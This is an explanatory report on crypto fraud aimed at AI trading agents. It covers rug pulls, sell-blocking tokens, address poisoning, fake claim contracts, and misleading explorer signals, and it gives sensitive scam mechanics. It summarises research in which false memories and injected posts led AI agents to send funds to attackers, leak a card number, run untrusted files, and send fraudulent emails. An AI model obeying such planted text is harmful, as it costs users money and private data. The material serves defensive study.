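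Xia and colleagues found this scheme on a large scale. They collected every trade and deposit on the second version of Uniswap from May to December 2020 and identified over 10,000 scam tokens, about half of all tokens listed there. The creators made at least $16 million from 39,762 potential victims, an average of about $400 each. More than 41,000 other addresses were used to help carry out the scams. These figures cover scam tokens of every kind, and many did not copy another token's name, so losses from counterfeits alone would be smaller.

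A deployer can also leave the pool in place and sell into it. In a pump-and-dump, the creators keep a large stock of tokens, promote them until the price rises, and then sell. Chen and colleagues classified 60,402 of the Solana rug pulls they identified as pump-and-dumps and 15,606 as liquidity withdrawals. They estimate that all the rug pulls together caused at least $151 million in direct losses.

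In the Solana schemes, the median time from a token's creation to the first fraudulent profit was less than an hour, and three quarters of the tokens reached that point within about five hours. Chen and colleagues' method is biased towards quick frauds. When they checked 100 tokens that it had not flagged, they found nine rug pulls that had unfolded over three to seven days. Even so, a blacklist that takes a day to add a new token would be too late to protect most buyers.

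### Tokens that buyers cannot sell

Some deployers don't need to hurry because their token's contract accepts purchases normally but cancels any attempt by an ordinary holder to sell. Buyers keep adding money to the pool and nobody takes any out, so the price appears only to rise.

The best-known example is the Squid Game token, named after the television series. Its contract followed the ERC-20 standard but contained a hidden rule that stopped ordinary users from selling and exempted the developer's address. *TRAPHUNTER* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the token caused losses of more than $3.3 million.

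Such rules are hard to spot by reading the code because they resemble routine administration. Wu and colleagues reproduce part of a scam contract in which a function that appears to calculate transfer fees also cancels any transfer to a recipient on a certain list. The owner can add an address to the list at any time through a separate function. If the owner adds the exchange's pool, buyers can no longer sell.

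On Solana, creators can't write this kind of rule into a token, because all the tokens in Chen and colleagues' study run on the same official program. But a creator may keep the power to freeze holders' accounts, which stops them from selling or transferring the token. Only 461 of the 76,469 rug pulls used this method.

TrapHunter is Wu and colleagues' tool for finding hidden sale restrictions and five other traps, such as an owner's power to raise transfer fees or create unlimited new tokens. It works in three stages:

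1. It breaks the contract's source code into possible paths of execution. It marks the places where one function depends on a value that another function can change, as with the fee function and the owner's list.
2. It compares these paths with a widely used standard token contract. A language model judges whether each difference looks like a trap or a legitimate feature. The model answers three times, and the majority decides.
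3. It tries to trigger each suspected trap on a copy of the blockchain. For a sale restriction, it makes a transfer that succeeds, calls the function that changes the setting, and repeats the transfer to see if it now fails.

Wu and colleagues tested TrapHunter on 269 malicious contracts, using DeepSeek-v3, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in turn. On average, it found 85.4% of the traps, and 81.8% of its warnings were correct. It did better on sale restrictions, finding 92.3% of them, and 90.0% of those warnings were correct. Pied-Piper, an older tool, found only 36.1% of the sale restrictions. TrapHunter was weakest at detecting tampering with balances, where 28.2% of its warnings were correct, because some legitimate tokens also adjust holders' balances directly.

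The team also tried TrapHunter with GPT-5 on 48 recently used Ethereum contracts. Two of the researchers had inspected these by hand and judged 25 malicious. TrapHunter flagged all 25, along with six of the 23 harmless ones. The sample is small, but it suggests that the results don't depend on famous scams in the test set.

A trading agent would have trouble using TrapHunter before every purchase. The analysis took about two and a half minutes per contract with DeepSeek and around 15 minutes with the other two models, though newer models may be quicker. It also needs the contract's source code, which many deployers never publish. A trial sale would take seconds and require no source code, but it can succeed while the trap is switched off, and the owner could switch the trap on after the purchase.

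A clean result from TrapHunter also doesn't establish which token the agent is looking at. A counterfeit USDC built on the standard contract has no trap to find, but its deployer could still empty the pool.

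## Look-alike addresses and forged transaction history

An agent that has found the genuine USDC contract also needs the recipient's address before it can pay anyone. People often copy this address from an earlier payment, and address poisoning exploits this habit. A scammer puts a look-alike address in the victim's transaction history, where the victim may later copy it by mistake.

The scam works best on chains such as Ethereum, where people keep the same address for years. It works less well on Bitcoin, where users mostly receive each payment at a new address and so have little reason to reuse an old one.

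### How a false record gets into the history

The largest theft of this kind in the year to July 2026 took 26 minutes. Bitquery's *Address poisoning on Ethereum*, a study by a company that sells blockchain data, reconstructs it from public records. Since December 2023 the victim had paid the same recipient 14 times, always with a test of 50 USDT followed by the full amount. On December 19, 2025, the victim sent another test, and these records appeared in the wallet's history:

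| Time (UTC) | Record | Other party's address |
|---|---|---|
| 15:06:47 | Sent 50 USDT | 0xbaf4b1af…f8b5 |
| 15:10:11 | Sent 0 USDT | 0xbaff2f13…f8b5 |
| 15:20:35 | Received half a cent in USDT | 0xbaff2f13…f8b5 |
| 15:32:59 | Sent 49,999,950 USDT | 0xbaff2f13…f8b5 |

The victim made the first and last payments, and the scammer created the two records in between. Address poisoning generally follows the same order:

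1. The scammer's software watches the public ledger and picks out a genuine payment.
2. The scammer obtains an address with the same first and last digits as the recipient's.
3. The scammer creates a transfer record that puts this address in the sender's history.
4. The sender wants to pay the recipient again and copies the look-alike address.

The first three steps can happen quickly. In a quarter of the thefts that Bitquery found, the fake appeared within ten minutes of the victim's first payment to the real recipient. The last step usually takes longer. Half of the victims paid the fake more than four and a half days after it first appeared, and one who lost $12.4 million in January 2026 paid it after 11 months.

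*Blockchain Address Poisoning* (Tsuchiya, Dong and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of false record. In a tiny transfer, the look-alike account sends the victim a small amount of real money, almost always less than $3. In a zero-value transfer, the history shows the victim sending zero units of a genuine token to the look-alike. In a counterfeit-token transfer, the history shows the victim sending the look-alike the same amount as in the genuine payment, but in a token the scammer created, perhaps with a symbol like USDTT.

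A zero-value or counterfeit-token transfer lists the victim as the sender, although the victim didn't sign it. A token's contract logs each transfer's sender, recipient and amount, and wallets and block explorers build the transaction history from these log entries. Anyone can call a token's "transferFrom" function and name somebody else's account as the sender. The contract normally checks that the amount doesn't exceed what the owner has approved for the caller. A stranger has an approval of zero, but a transfer of zero doesn't exceed it, so the contract accepts the call and logs a transfer from the victim, although no money moves.

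A scammer with a counterfeit token doesn't need this loophole, because they wrote the token's contract and can make it log a transfer of any amount between any two accounts. Ether transfers are harder to fake because only the holder of the private key can send Ether from an ordinary account.

Token developers could close the loophole by rejecting zero-value transfers that the owner hasn't approved. Tsuchiya and colleagues report that the developer community decided against this because some existing programs rely on such transfers.

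### What a matching address costs

Each hexadecimal digit has 16 possible values, so a random address has a 1 in 16ᵏ chance of matching *k* chosen digits. A scammer needs about 16ᵏ attempts on average to find a match. In each attempt, the scammer picks a random private key and calculates its address, because nobody knows a practical way to derive a private key from its address. When an address matches, the scammer already has its key and can spend whatever arrives there.

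Tsuchiya and colleagues measured about 82,000 attempts per second on a MacBook Air and 516 million on a server's graphics processor. At those speeds, a match takes the following time on average:

| Digits to match | Average attempts | Laptop | One graphics processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17 million | 3 minutes | 0.03 seconds |
| 7 | 268 million | 55 minutes | Half a second |
| 8 | 4.3 billion | 15 hours | 8 seconds |
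| 10 | 1.1 trillion | 5 months | 35 minutes |
| 14 | 72,000 trillion | 28,000 years | 4 years |

In the $50 million theft, the look-alike address matched the intended one in only seven digits, the first three and the last four. Matching a few digits is often enough to deceive a user because wallets shorten the addresses they display. When Tsuchiya and colleagues checked in January 2025, MetaMask and Phantom showed the first four and last four digits, and Trust Wallet showed the first two and last four.

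A scammer can save work by searching for many addresses at once. If the scammer can imitate any one of *r* recipients, a *k*-digit match takes about 16ᵏ / *r* attempts on average. With a million recipients, a 14-digit match takes less than two days on one server without a graphics processor. Three of the four largest groups of scammers that Tsuchiya and colleagues identified had reached 14 digits. The largest group had reached 20, which would have taken more than 41,000 such servers two years, so the researchers suspect that it used graphics processors.

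When scammers compete for the same victim, those whose look-alike addresses match more digits of the real one have an advantage. In 79% of the successful attacks on Ethereum, the victim's history contained several look-alikes of the same address, and victims tended to choose the closest match or the one that arrived first. But matching all 40 digits would take about 10⁴⁸ attempts, far more than any computer could make, so comparing the whole address with a trusted copy exposes every look-alike.

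### The loss of 1,155 WBTC

In May 2024 an Ethereum user sent 1,155 WBTC, worth about $70 million, to a look-alike address. WBTC is a token that tracks the price of bitcoin. Dau and colleagues report that the victim had first sent 0.05 ETH to the intended recipient, possibly as a test. A few minutes later, the look-alike address sent the victim zero ETH and 0.05 units of a fake token. The victim made the large payment about an hour after that. CoinDesk (2024) also reported that an imitation of the 0.05 ETH transfer had fooled the victim.

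Both addresses have the same first four digits (d9A1) and last six (853a91). (Dau and colleagues write in their introduction that five trailing digits match, but the addresses printed in their example share six.) Matching ten digits of one particular address takes 1.1 trillion attempts on average, or about 35 minutes on the graphics processor in the table. The fake appeared sooner, so the scammer may have used several processors or already had the address from an earlier search.

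The victim recovered most of the money. According to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Wallet loses over $72 million to address poisoning*, the two sides agreed that the scammer would keep $7.2 million as a "bounty". Estimates of total losses that count the full original transfer therefore overstate what victims ultimately lost.

### Counting the attempts and the losses

In September 2026, Dau and colleagues published a count of poisoning transfers on Ethereum from November 2022 to May 2025. They counted a transfer if it was worth less than about $3 or used a fake token, and if it involved an address that shared at least the first three and last three digits with an address the target had already paid. They found about 3.9 million such transfers in ether, 14.8 million in genuine tokens and 37.7 million in fake tokens. About 88% of these records list the target as the sender, so a history that shows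 only outgoing payments still contains most of them.

In the same data, victims made 4,209 payments to look-alike addresses, totaling about $166 million. The WBTC payment and a 2023 payment of 20 million USDT make up more than half of that sum. Tether, the issuer of USDT, blocked the receiving address within an hour of the 2023 payment, before the scammer could move the money.

Other studies give different totals. The earliest of those compared here, *Characterizing Ethereum Address Poisoning Attack* (Guan and Li, 2024), puts potential losses at up to $144 million and confirms about $90 million.

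| Study | Chain and period | Real payments included | Poisoning attempts | Victims' payments | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guan and Li | Ethereum, Nov 2022 to Feb 2024 | Various crypto assets | Millions | From over 1,800 addresses | About $90 million confirmed |
| Tsuchiya and colleagues | Ethereum, July 2022 to June 2024 | Three dollar-pegged tokens | 17.4 million | 1,738 | $79.3 million |
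| Tsuchiya and colleagues | Binance Smart Chain, same period | Dollar-pegged tokens | 252.7 million | 4,895 | $4.5 million |
| Dau and colleagues | Ethereum, Nov 2022 to May 2025 | Ether and 100 leading tokens | 56.4 million | 4,209 | $166.3 million |
| Bitquery | Ethereum, Aug 2025 to July 2026 | Ether and five leading tokens | 67.0 million | 1,697 | $76.1 million |

The WBTC theft accounts for much of the gap between Tsuchiya and colleagues' total and Dau and colleagues' total. Tsuchiya and colleagues detected the poisoned record but missed the payment because they tracked only dollar-pegged tokens. Without that payment, Dau and colleagues' total would be about $96 million, compared with Tsuchiya and colleagues' $79 million for Ethereum. Dau and colleagues also covered ten more months and more kinds of assets. The two teams largely agree on what counts as poisoning, since 93% of the Ethereum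 records in the earlier dataset also appear in the later one.

The number of attempts is a poor measure of the harm. Binance Smart Chain, which uses Ethereum's address format, had 94% of the attempts that Tsuchiya and colleagues counted but only 5% of the losses. A poisoning transfer there cost about a cent, compared with about a dollar on Ethereum, so scammers could afford to send many more.

The number of digits that must match can change the total even more. Bitquery's first count for the year to July 2026 covered only tokens and came to $7.8 million. Adding payments in ether raised it to $22.3 million. Both counts required four matching digits at each end, so they missed the $50 million theft. In October 2026 Bitquery corrected its study to accept three at each end, and the total rose to $76.1 million.

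A looser rule can mistake coincidences for thefts. To check for this, Bitquery repeated the count using digits from the middle of each address, which scammers have no reason to copy. Among wallets that had paid no more than 1,000 addresses, the looser rule added 342 thefts, while the middle digits produced none. Among busier wallets, the looser rule added 210 and the middle digits produced 185, so most of the 210 were probably coincidences. Bitquery kept the four-digit rule for the busier wallets.

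Only about one poisoned wallet in 4,900 sent money to a look-alike address in the year Bitquery studied, and the median theft was $300. Scammers spent about $19.2 million on network fees and stole roughly four times as much, most of it in two thefts. Their attempts also fill the chain with useless records. *There Will Be Spam* (Pahari, Messias and Torres, 2026) examined Ethereum transactions that ran successfully but changed nothing except the fees paid, and found that 53% of them were address poisoning.

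### When an agent looks up the last payment

None of these studies separates wallets run by AI agents from those run by people, so agents' losses are unknown. Software can compare all 40 digits of two addresses instantly, which people can't, but it needs a trusted address to compare against. If a user says "pay the same address as last time" and the agent has only the transaction history to consult, it may take a poisoned address from that history, check it against the same entry, and find that they match.

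After the test payment, the most recent outgoing transfer in the $50 million wallet's history was the zero-value transfer to the fake address. An agent managing the wallet would have lost the money if it had copied the recipient's address from that record.

The agent could do better by ignoring transfers of zero, but it would also have to check the token's contract address, because a forged record can show a payment of 50 counterfeit "USDT" to the look-alike address. It could also check who signed the transaction that contains the transfer. The owner of an ordinary account normally signs its genuine payments, while somebody else signs the transaction that creates a forged record.

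An address in a wallet's signed payments may still be fake, because the owner may already have paid it by mistake. Tsuchiya and colleagues found a victim who sent 1.999 million USDC to a look-alike address and another 2 million within ten blocks, or about two minutes. After the first transfer, an agent that relied on the wallet's signed payments would have found the look-alike address among them.

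If a tool shortens addresses to their first three and last four digits, every row of the December history shows 0xbaf…f8b5, and no language model could tell the two accounts apart. The agent also can't use a shortened address in a transaction, so it has to look up the full one. If it searches the history for an address with the same first and last digits, it may get the wrong one. Payment tools should therefore return full addresses, even if a person's screen shows only part of them.

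An agent may also see more false records than a person does. In the January 2025 check, Trust Wallet and Phantom hid zero-value and counterfeit-token transfers but still showed tiny transfers. A tool that reads transfer logs directly from the chain returns every transfer unless its developer adds a filter.

Agents that trade often are likely to attract this scam. Among the victims in Tsuchiya and colleagues' data, those who made more transfers tended to receive more poisoning attempts, with a rank correlation of 0.7 (1 would mean identical rankings). Scammers also favoured accounts with large balances.

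A test payment doesn't solve the problem and can give a scammer something to copy. Bitquery recommends taking the address for the main payment from wherever the user first verified it, not from the record of the test. An agent can follow this rule by storing the full address before the test and using the stored copy for both payments. This protects the user only if nobody else can change what the agent has stored. (Tests of whether models notice poisoned addresses when they review transactions belong with the other transaction checks, covered later.)

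### False entries in an agent's memory

Many agents save past conversations and actions to refer to later. In *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025) showed that an outsider could plant false entries in these records and redirect payments. They experimented on ElizaOS, an open-source framework for building agents that can trade cryptocurrency and post on social media.

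The researchers first tried a simple prompt injection. They connected an agent to an X account and an Ethereum wallet, then posted a reply asking the agent for ether. It sent 0.001 ETH of real money. Spotlighting, which labels outside text as untrusted, stopped this attack.

The same defence failed against false memories. ElizaOS kept messages from different users and platforms in one shared database and gave them to the model as background for later requests. The researchers sent the agent a Discord message that contained false entries and ended with a harmless question. The agent answered the question but saved the whole message. When a user later asked on X for a transfer, the agent sent the coins to the researchers' address. The experiment used a test network, where coins have no value.

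An agent's memory can therefore have the same weakness as a wallet's transaction history, because strangers can add entries that look like records of the owner's actions. Many of the false memories in this study also contained instructions for the agent, whereas a poisoned transaction record contains only a misleading address. Those memories are partly a form of prompt injection, and the results don't show how often an agent would copy a look-alike address from its own history.

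Patlan and colleagues built a benchmark, CrAIBench, to measure the problem more widely. It has 685 attacks and 166 tasks, including token transfers, trades and votes in online organisations. Some attacks are meant to change a detail of the user's request, such as the recipient or the token, and others are meant to make the agent do something the user never asked for.

The main experiment put the same false text in either the agent's memory or a tool's output. The researchers made the tool version more persuasive by adding the user's name, the model's name and a note that the message was important, while they introduced the memory version with a neutral sentence saying that it came from past plans. The memory version still worked better on all four models (GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet). Against the strongest model, false memories succeeded 55.1% of the time,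 while false tool output almost never worked.

In this comparison, CrAIBench places the retrieved memory entries beside the user's request and describes them as relevant to the current task, so a model has some reason to trust them. Agents that record who wrote each entry, or keep separate memories for different users, might do better. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the 55.1% figure may not apply to current agents.

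The researchers tried three sets of standing instructions: a default version, one that warned the model about harmful instructions in its memory or tools, and one that told it to ask the user before any financial transaction. The stricter instructions greatly reduced attacks through tool output but left agents vulnerable to false memories. In *When Your AI Assistant Gets Gaslit*, Princeton's summary of the research, d'Oleire Uquillas explains that asking for confirmation helped so little because the agent offered the attacker's address as the default. A user who approved without checking the address would still have sent the money to the attacker.

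Further training worked much better than instructions alone, which stopped only about 30% of the attacks on Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, a fairly small open model. The researchers trained this model on 2,199 blockchain requests with false memories added and 3,000 ordinary requests. They then tested it with 121 attacks on 31 single-step tasks. The attacks' success rate fell from 85.1% to 1.7%, and the model completed the user's request much more often during an attack.

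That result covers simple tasks and false memories similar to those in the training data. The researchers did not report how the trained model performed on the longer tasks that make up most of CrAIBench, where an agent may have to read a file or check a price before it acts. An attacker could also write false memories unlike those the model saw in training.

Patlan and colleagues also discuss an allowlist, a fixed list of addresses to which the wallet may send money. If the wallet's own code enforces the list, a false memory can't make the agent pay any other address. But users who often pay new people would have to keep updating the list, and an attacker who could change it, or persuade the user to, would bypass the protection.

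## Contracts and counterparties that pose as legitimate services

An agent that holds genuine tokens can still lose them by dealing with the wrong service. A phishing contract usually imitates something that people use every day, and its author can give its functions whatever names a caller would expect. Four disguises are common:

| Disguise | What the victim expects | What the call does | Visible difference from the genuine service |
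|---|---|---|---|
| Airdrop claim | Free tokens | Lets the scammer withdraw tokens the victim already owns | The request is an "approve" for one of the victim's own tokens, with an unknown spender |
| Exchange pool | A swap at the quoted price | Takes the payment and returns almost nothing | The exchange does not list the contract's address |
| Bridge | The same amount on another chain | Sends the deposit to the contract's owner | Earlier deposits have no matching payouts on the other chain |
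| Payee with a known firm's name | A paid service | Pays a stranger | The web domain or receiving address is not the firm's |

### Fake claims, pools and bridges

In an airdrop, a project gives away tokens, often to people who used its service early. A genuine claim moves tokens from the project to the user, so it doesn't require withdrawing the user's USDC. A fake claim page sends the wallet an "approve" call to sign, with the scammer's contract as the spender. The call's "to" field contains the genuine USDC contract's address, while the scammer's address is in the data field, so an agent that checks only the "to" field will miss it.

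Some legitimate token claims need an approval. When a project replaces an old token with a new one, its contract may have to collect the old token first, but it doesn't need approval for any other token. USDC and some other tokens accept a signed message in place of an "approve" transaction, so a request to "sign to prove eligibility" can be a request for approval.

A fake exchange pool can quote the market price and then pay out far less, because the quote and the swap are separate functions and nothing forces them to agree. Suppose an agent asks what 1,000 USDC will buy, and the contract looks up the market price and quotes 0.4 ETH. The agent requests the swap with a minimum of 0.396 ETH. The contract takes the 1,000 USDC and pays out 0.0004 ETH, worth about $1. Uniswap's router would have compared the payout with the minimum and cancelled the trade, but the scammer's contract omits that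 check. A minimum therefore protects the agent only if code outside the scammer's control enforces it.

A fake bridge is harder to recognise from the transaction itself, because a genuine bridge also takes tokens from the wallet and returns nothing on the same chain. The payout arrives on the other chain, normally after a delay. An agent can learn more by checking whether each earlier user's deposit led to a payout. An empty balance is another warning sign in a bridge that is supposed to lock up deposits, though some legitimate bridges destroy the deposited tokens or pass them on to whoever advanced the payout.

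Reading the code may not reveal where deposits go. *Understanding and Characterizing Obfuscated Funds Transfers in Ethereum Smart Contracts* (2025) reports that early malicious contracts sent money straight to a private account, which simple rule-based tools could detect. Scammers have since moved to more complicated code that hides the destination.

### How an approval can cause a loss weeks later

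A contract with an approval can take the remaining approved amount or the wallet's balance, whichever is smaller. The balance can grow after the agent has signed. In this invented example, a wallet holds 200 USDC when its agent approves a fake airdrop contract:

| Day | Event | With an unlimited approval | With an approval of 200 USDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent signs the approval | 200 USDC at risk | 200 USDC at risk |
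| 20 | The owner deposits 9,800 USDC | 10,000 USDC at risk | 200 USDC at risk |
| 21 | The scammer withdraws the maximum | 10,000 USDC lost | 200 USDC lost |
| 40 | The owner deposits 5,000 USDC | 5,000 USDC at risk | Nothing at risk |

"Unlimited" here means the largest number that fits in the field, 2²⁵⁶ − 1, or about 10⁷⁷ of the token's smallest units. The USDC contract subtracts each withdrawal from the approval, but a 10,000 USDC withdrawal leaves it practically unlimited.

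Etherscan's *How to Safely Interact with Smart Contracts on the Explorer* warns that a contract can use what remains of an approval later without another signature. The scammer can therefore wait for a large deposit, using software that watches the wallet and withdraws as soon as the money arrives. Until then, an agent that checks its balance after the claim will find all 200 USDC still there, and may record the contract as safe.

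A request for an unlimited approval doesn't prove fraud. Many legitimate services ask for one to save users from paying for a new approval each time. An agent can still approve only the amount it needs, which would have limited the loss in the example to 200 USDC.

### What a contract's description proves

An agent that looks up an unfamiliar contract will find several reassuring details, written by different people:

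| Signal | Who controls it | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Contract name | The author of the code | Nothing about who runs the contract |
| Function names | The author of the code | Nothing about what the functions do |
| Verified source code | Anyone can submit the code, and the explorer checks it | The published code matches the deployed code |
| Explorer's name tag | The explorer's staff | The staff believe they know whose address it is |
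| Transaction count | Anyone who pays the fees | People or programs have called the contract |
| Audit badge | An auditor, or whoever copied the badge | At most, that somebody reviewed a version of the code |

A function called "claim" can contain any instructions, including one that takes the caller's tokens. If the source code isn't public, even the name may be a guess, because explorers find it by looking up the transaction's four-byte function code in a database of known names. *Spam or Legit?*, from the open-source verification service Sourcify, reports 2,789 four-byte codes that belonged to more than one function or similar item. Eight entries shared the code for "transfer", and one of them began with "fakeTransfer". People create some of these matches on purpose, but others are accidental, such as the one between "iceCreamVan" and "bought".

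Sourcify's *Making Clear Signing the default on Ethereum* reports that wallet makers and security groups launched a shared registry of readable descriptions for contract functions in May 2026. These descriptions don't depend on the names a deployer chooses. The registry's value will depend on who checks the entries, and Sourcify still planned to set up a process for reviewers in the second half of 2026.

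### What "verified" means on an explorer

Developers write contracts in a readable programming language and compile them into bytecode, the form that the blockchain runs. To verify a contract, somebody submits source code and the contract's address to a verification service. The service compiles the code and compares the result with the bytecode at that address. If they match, it publishes the source code and marks the contract as verified.

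Source code verification lets auditors and agents read a contract's code, but it doesn't check that the contract is safe. Sourcify's *What is source code verification?* explains that the service doesn't examine what the contract does, and that the published code can itself be malicious. In Sourcify's *We tried to fix blind signing, here's what we learned*, a developer of the service wishes verification had a better name, such as "open-sourced contracts". The same post warns that a contract that looks like Uniswap may be a verified copy at another address.

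A scammer who copies Uniswap's code may not have to submit it to Etherscan for verification. According to Etherscan's *Types of Contract Verification*, a new contract automatically gets a "similar match" badge if its bytecode matches that of a contract already verified there. This check ignores the settings chosen at deployment, which can include the owner's address, so a copy of a legitimate bridge could have clean, verified code but be owned by a thief. An "exact match" does cover these settings, but the agent still has to find out whose address they contain.

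The verified code may also be only part of the program. Many services use a proxy, a contract that passes the user's call to a second contract containing the main logic. If the proxy's owner can switch it to a different second contract, the service's behavior can change without any edit to either contract's code.

Language models can lose track of connections between contracts at different addresses. In *When Verified Source Becomes Attack Input*, Huang, Ji and colleagues (2026) spread vulnerable contracts across several addresses to protect honest projects from AI-assisted attackers. AI agents then correctly identified the flaw in 6.6% of cases, down from 23.5%. A scammer could use the same method to hide a trap.

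### False source code on verified contracts

Even verified source code has sometimes failed to match the deployed contract. *Abusing the Ethereum Smart Contract Verification Services for Fun and Profit* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2024) examined Etherscan, Sourcify and the explorer Blockscout, and found eight types of flaw that could lead them to publish false or misleading source code. Etherscan had four of these, Sourcify seven and Blockscout all eight, for a total of 19.

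Three of the types let a stranger attach false source code to someone else's contract. None of the services required the deployer's permission, and less than 1% of contracts on each had been verified by hand, so most were open to this kind of abuse. In one real case on a test network, an attacker targeted a contract called L1Weth by submitting code for "LlWeth", with a lower-case L in place of the 1, and included a phishing link and a fake Discord channel. An agent that assumed the explorer's source page was written by the developer could have followed the link. On Etherscan and Blockscout, the real developers couldn't replace code that someone else had already submitted.

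The other five types let a dishonest deployer publish harmless code for a harmful contract. One involves libraries, which are code at another address that a contract can call. The services checked the main contract but not whether the submitted library matched the one the contract called. Ma and colleagues found 244 contracts on Ethereum whose submitted and called libraries seemed to differ, and confirmed at least six cases where someone had published a benign library in place of a harmful one.

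One example is the exchange Saddle Finance, though its case looks more like a mistake than a scam. Its contract used an old library with a pricing error, but the published source contained the corrected version, so anyone who checked the published price calculation would have found nothing wrong. Attackers exploited the error, causing a loss of $7.2 million.

Another flaw let a deployer destroy a contract and put different code at the same address while the old source code stayed on display. An attacker used this against Tornado Cash, a service that hides the trail of cryptocurrency payments and lets its users vote on changes. The attacker submitted a proposal with harmless verified code, then replaced that code with malicious code, and the service lost about $750,000.

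These cases show that the danger is real, but confirmed abuse was rare. Ma and colleagues estimate that strangers could have used the flaws to attach false code to about 58.9 million contracts. This figure includes every exposed contract, whether or not anyone attacked it.

### What the explorers have changed since

The services confirmed 15 of the 19 flaws. By the time Ma and colleagues published, Sourcify and Blockscout had fixed ten, several within 12 hours. The researchers list none of Etherscan's four flaws as confirmed or fixed. Etherscan doesn't appear to have said publicly what happened to them, and outsiders can't easily check because its code is closed. Blockscout had added a fix for the library problem, but the other two services had not, and they argued that users should watch for such tricks themselves.

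Before the study, Etherscan had tightened one of its rules because vandals had been resubmitting source code for "similar match" contracts with added comments, graffiti and renamed files. According to Etherscan's *Update on Similar Match Contract Verification*, developers who want to upgrade such a match must first prove that they own the contract.

An Ethereum upgrade in March 2024 mostly blocked the method used against Tornado Cash. Destroying a contract now erases its code only if this happens in the transaction that created it. Other chains may have different rules.

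Sourcify (2025) reports replacing its file storage with a database and setting up a shared collection of verified contracts with the explorers Blockscout and Routescan. It also forwards each new submission to both explorers and to Etherscan. By mid-2026, Sourcify had 38.5 million verified contracts, up from 11 million at the end of 2025 (Sourcify, 2026).

Wider coverage gives agents more code to read, but explorers that list the same contract may not have checked it independently. Ma and colleagues found that Blockscout accepted Sourcify's results without rechecking them, so a false match on one service appeared on both. A second explorer is more useful to an agent if it does its own comparison.

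### Name tags, transaction counts and audit badges

A name tag such as "Coinbase 10" is better evidence of identity than verified source code, because Etherscan's staff decide whether to add it. Etherscan's *Public Name Tags, Labels & Public Notes* explains that the staff tag a private person's address only after that person has publicly claimed it. These claims can be false, and Etherscan accepts reports of wrong tags. New phishing contracts usually have no tag, but many legitimate contracts have none either.

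Some of the text on an Etherscan page can come from the people it describes. The owner of a verified token contract can submit the token information that Etherscan displays, according to Etherscan's *Verifying Contracts*. Etherscan also displays names from the Ethereum Name Service, which users register for themselves. If an agent's tool combines this text with labels from Etherscan's staff in a single "label" field, the agent can't tell which labels the staff assigned and which are claims made by the deployer. The tool should return the source of each label along with its text.

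A scammer can cheaply inflate a contract's transaction count. At one cent per call, roughly the cost of a poisoning transfer on Binance Smart Chain, 10,000 calls would cost $100. Victims' transactions also add to the count, so a successful scam can look like a popular service.

An audit is a review of a contract's code by outside specialists. An audit badge on a website is only an image, so an agent should look for the report on the auditor's own site and check that it covers the right contract address. A genuine report covers a particular version of the code, and auditors vary in quality. A scammer can copy audited code exactly and change the owner. Etherscan shows audit information from other companies but doesn't audit contracts itself.

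### Payees and agent registries

Agents increasingly pay for data, computing and other agents' services. One common method is x402, which the exchange Coinbase started. When an agent requests something that costs money, the server replies with payment instructions, including the address to pay, and the agent pays and repeats the request. An impostor's website can therefore supply the impostor's own address, and the payment will go through normally. The web domain may be the only visible clue to the fraud, since a server can give any company name in its reply.

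A public registry can make a payee easier to recognise. ERC-8004, a proposed Ethereum standard, gives each registered agent an identifier that belongs to a blockchain account. The identifier links to a file that lists the agent's name, its services and the web addresses where others can reach it. Registration proves that whoever controlled the account created the entry. It also lets customers check that the identifier is the same as last time.

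The registrant writes the name in the registration file, so registration doesn't prove that the name is true. Anyone can register an agent under a well-known firm's name, just as anyone can deploy a token called USDC. The registry doesn't check passports or company records, and it can't show whether the agent will deliver what it sells.

ERC-8004 also lets customers leave feedback, which may help expose agents that repeatedly cheat. But one person can open many accounts and praise their own agent from all of them. Owners can also transfer an agent's identifier, so a scammer could buy one with a good record. Feedback is harder to fake when it comes from people a prospective customer already knows.

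In *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, Gong (2026) lists identity, authorisation and accountability as problems that remain in systems with such registries. A program can start trading on a public blockchain without the identification and legal checks that a firm must complete before opening an account in conventional finance. Gong argues that a person or institution should remain legally responsible for an agent's actions, but a cheated customer must first find out who that is.

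Escrow can limit the damage from a dishonest seller by holding the buyer's money until the work is done. *SoK: Security of Autonomous LLM Agents in Agentic Commerce* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes ERC-8183, a standard proposed in March 2026 in which an evaluator decides whether the seller has delivered. The standard's developers say that agents on one platform had already paid each other over $3 million without escrow, though nobody has audited the figure. Under ERC-8183, the buyer must still trust the evaluator, because a seller that secretly controls it can approve its own work.

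### Agents that followed links from Reddit

Agents may also trust a payee because of where they found the link. Li, Zhou and colleagues at Columbia University and the University of Maryland tested this in *Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable to Simple Yet Dangerous Attacks* (February 2025). Their test agent was Computer Use, an Anthropic agent that operates a computer through its screen, and they gave it a credit card number to protect. They made up a refrigerator, advertised it on Reddit and built a website for it with a form that asked for card details.

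The agent revealed the card number and address in all 10 trials when it started from a Reddit post that linked to the website, but revealed nothing in any of the 10 trials when the researchers gave it the website's URL directly. Ten trials per condition is few, but chance is very unlikely to produce such a clear split.

Li and colleagues conclude that the agent trusted the site because the link came from an established platform. That is plausible, but the Reddit posts also contained instructions to visit the site and complete the user's request there, so the comparison changed two things at once. The instructions may have mattered more than Reddit's reputation. Testing a post with only a link would have helped to separate the two explanations.

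Each recorded trial also began with the agent already on the attacker's post, so the counts don't show how often a shopping agent would find such a post by itself. The researchers planned to count results for a second agent, MultiOn, but it went offline first. Computer Use has changed a great deal since early 2025, and current agents may do better.

The same agent also downloaded and ran an untrusted file in 10 out of 10 trials, and sent fraudulent emails to the user's contacts in all 10 of another set. The plainest posts, which had no pictures and made little attempt to justify the request, worked best, though most people would have been suspicious of them.

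Li and colleagues point out that a filter on the agent's output would not solve the problem, because the output is the same whether the agent sends a card number to a real shop or a fake one. They recommend keeping a list of trusted web domains and asking the user to confirm before the agent visits a new one. In this test, a list that included Reddit but not the refrigerator site would have stopped the agent before it reached the form.

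## How reassuring text affects a model's judgment

An agent can have a language model inspect an unfamiliar contract before sending it money. The inspection is useful only if the model judges the contract by what its code does. A deployer can put reassuring text in the contract, and a model that relies on this text may approve a contract that steals the money.

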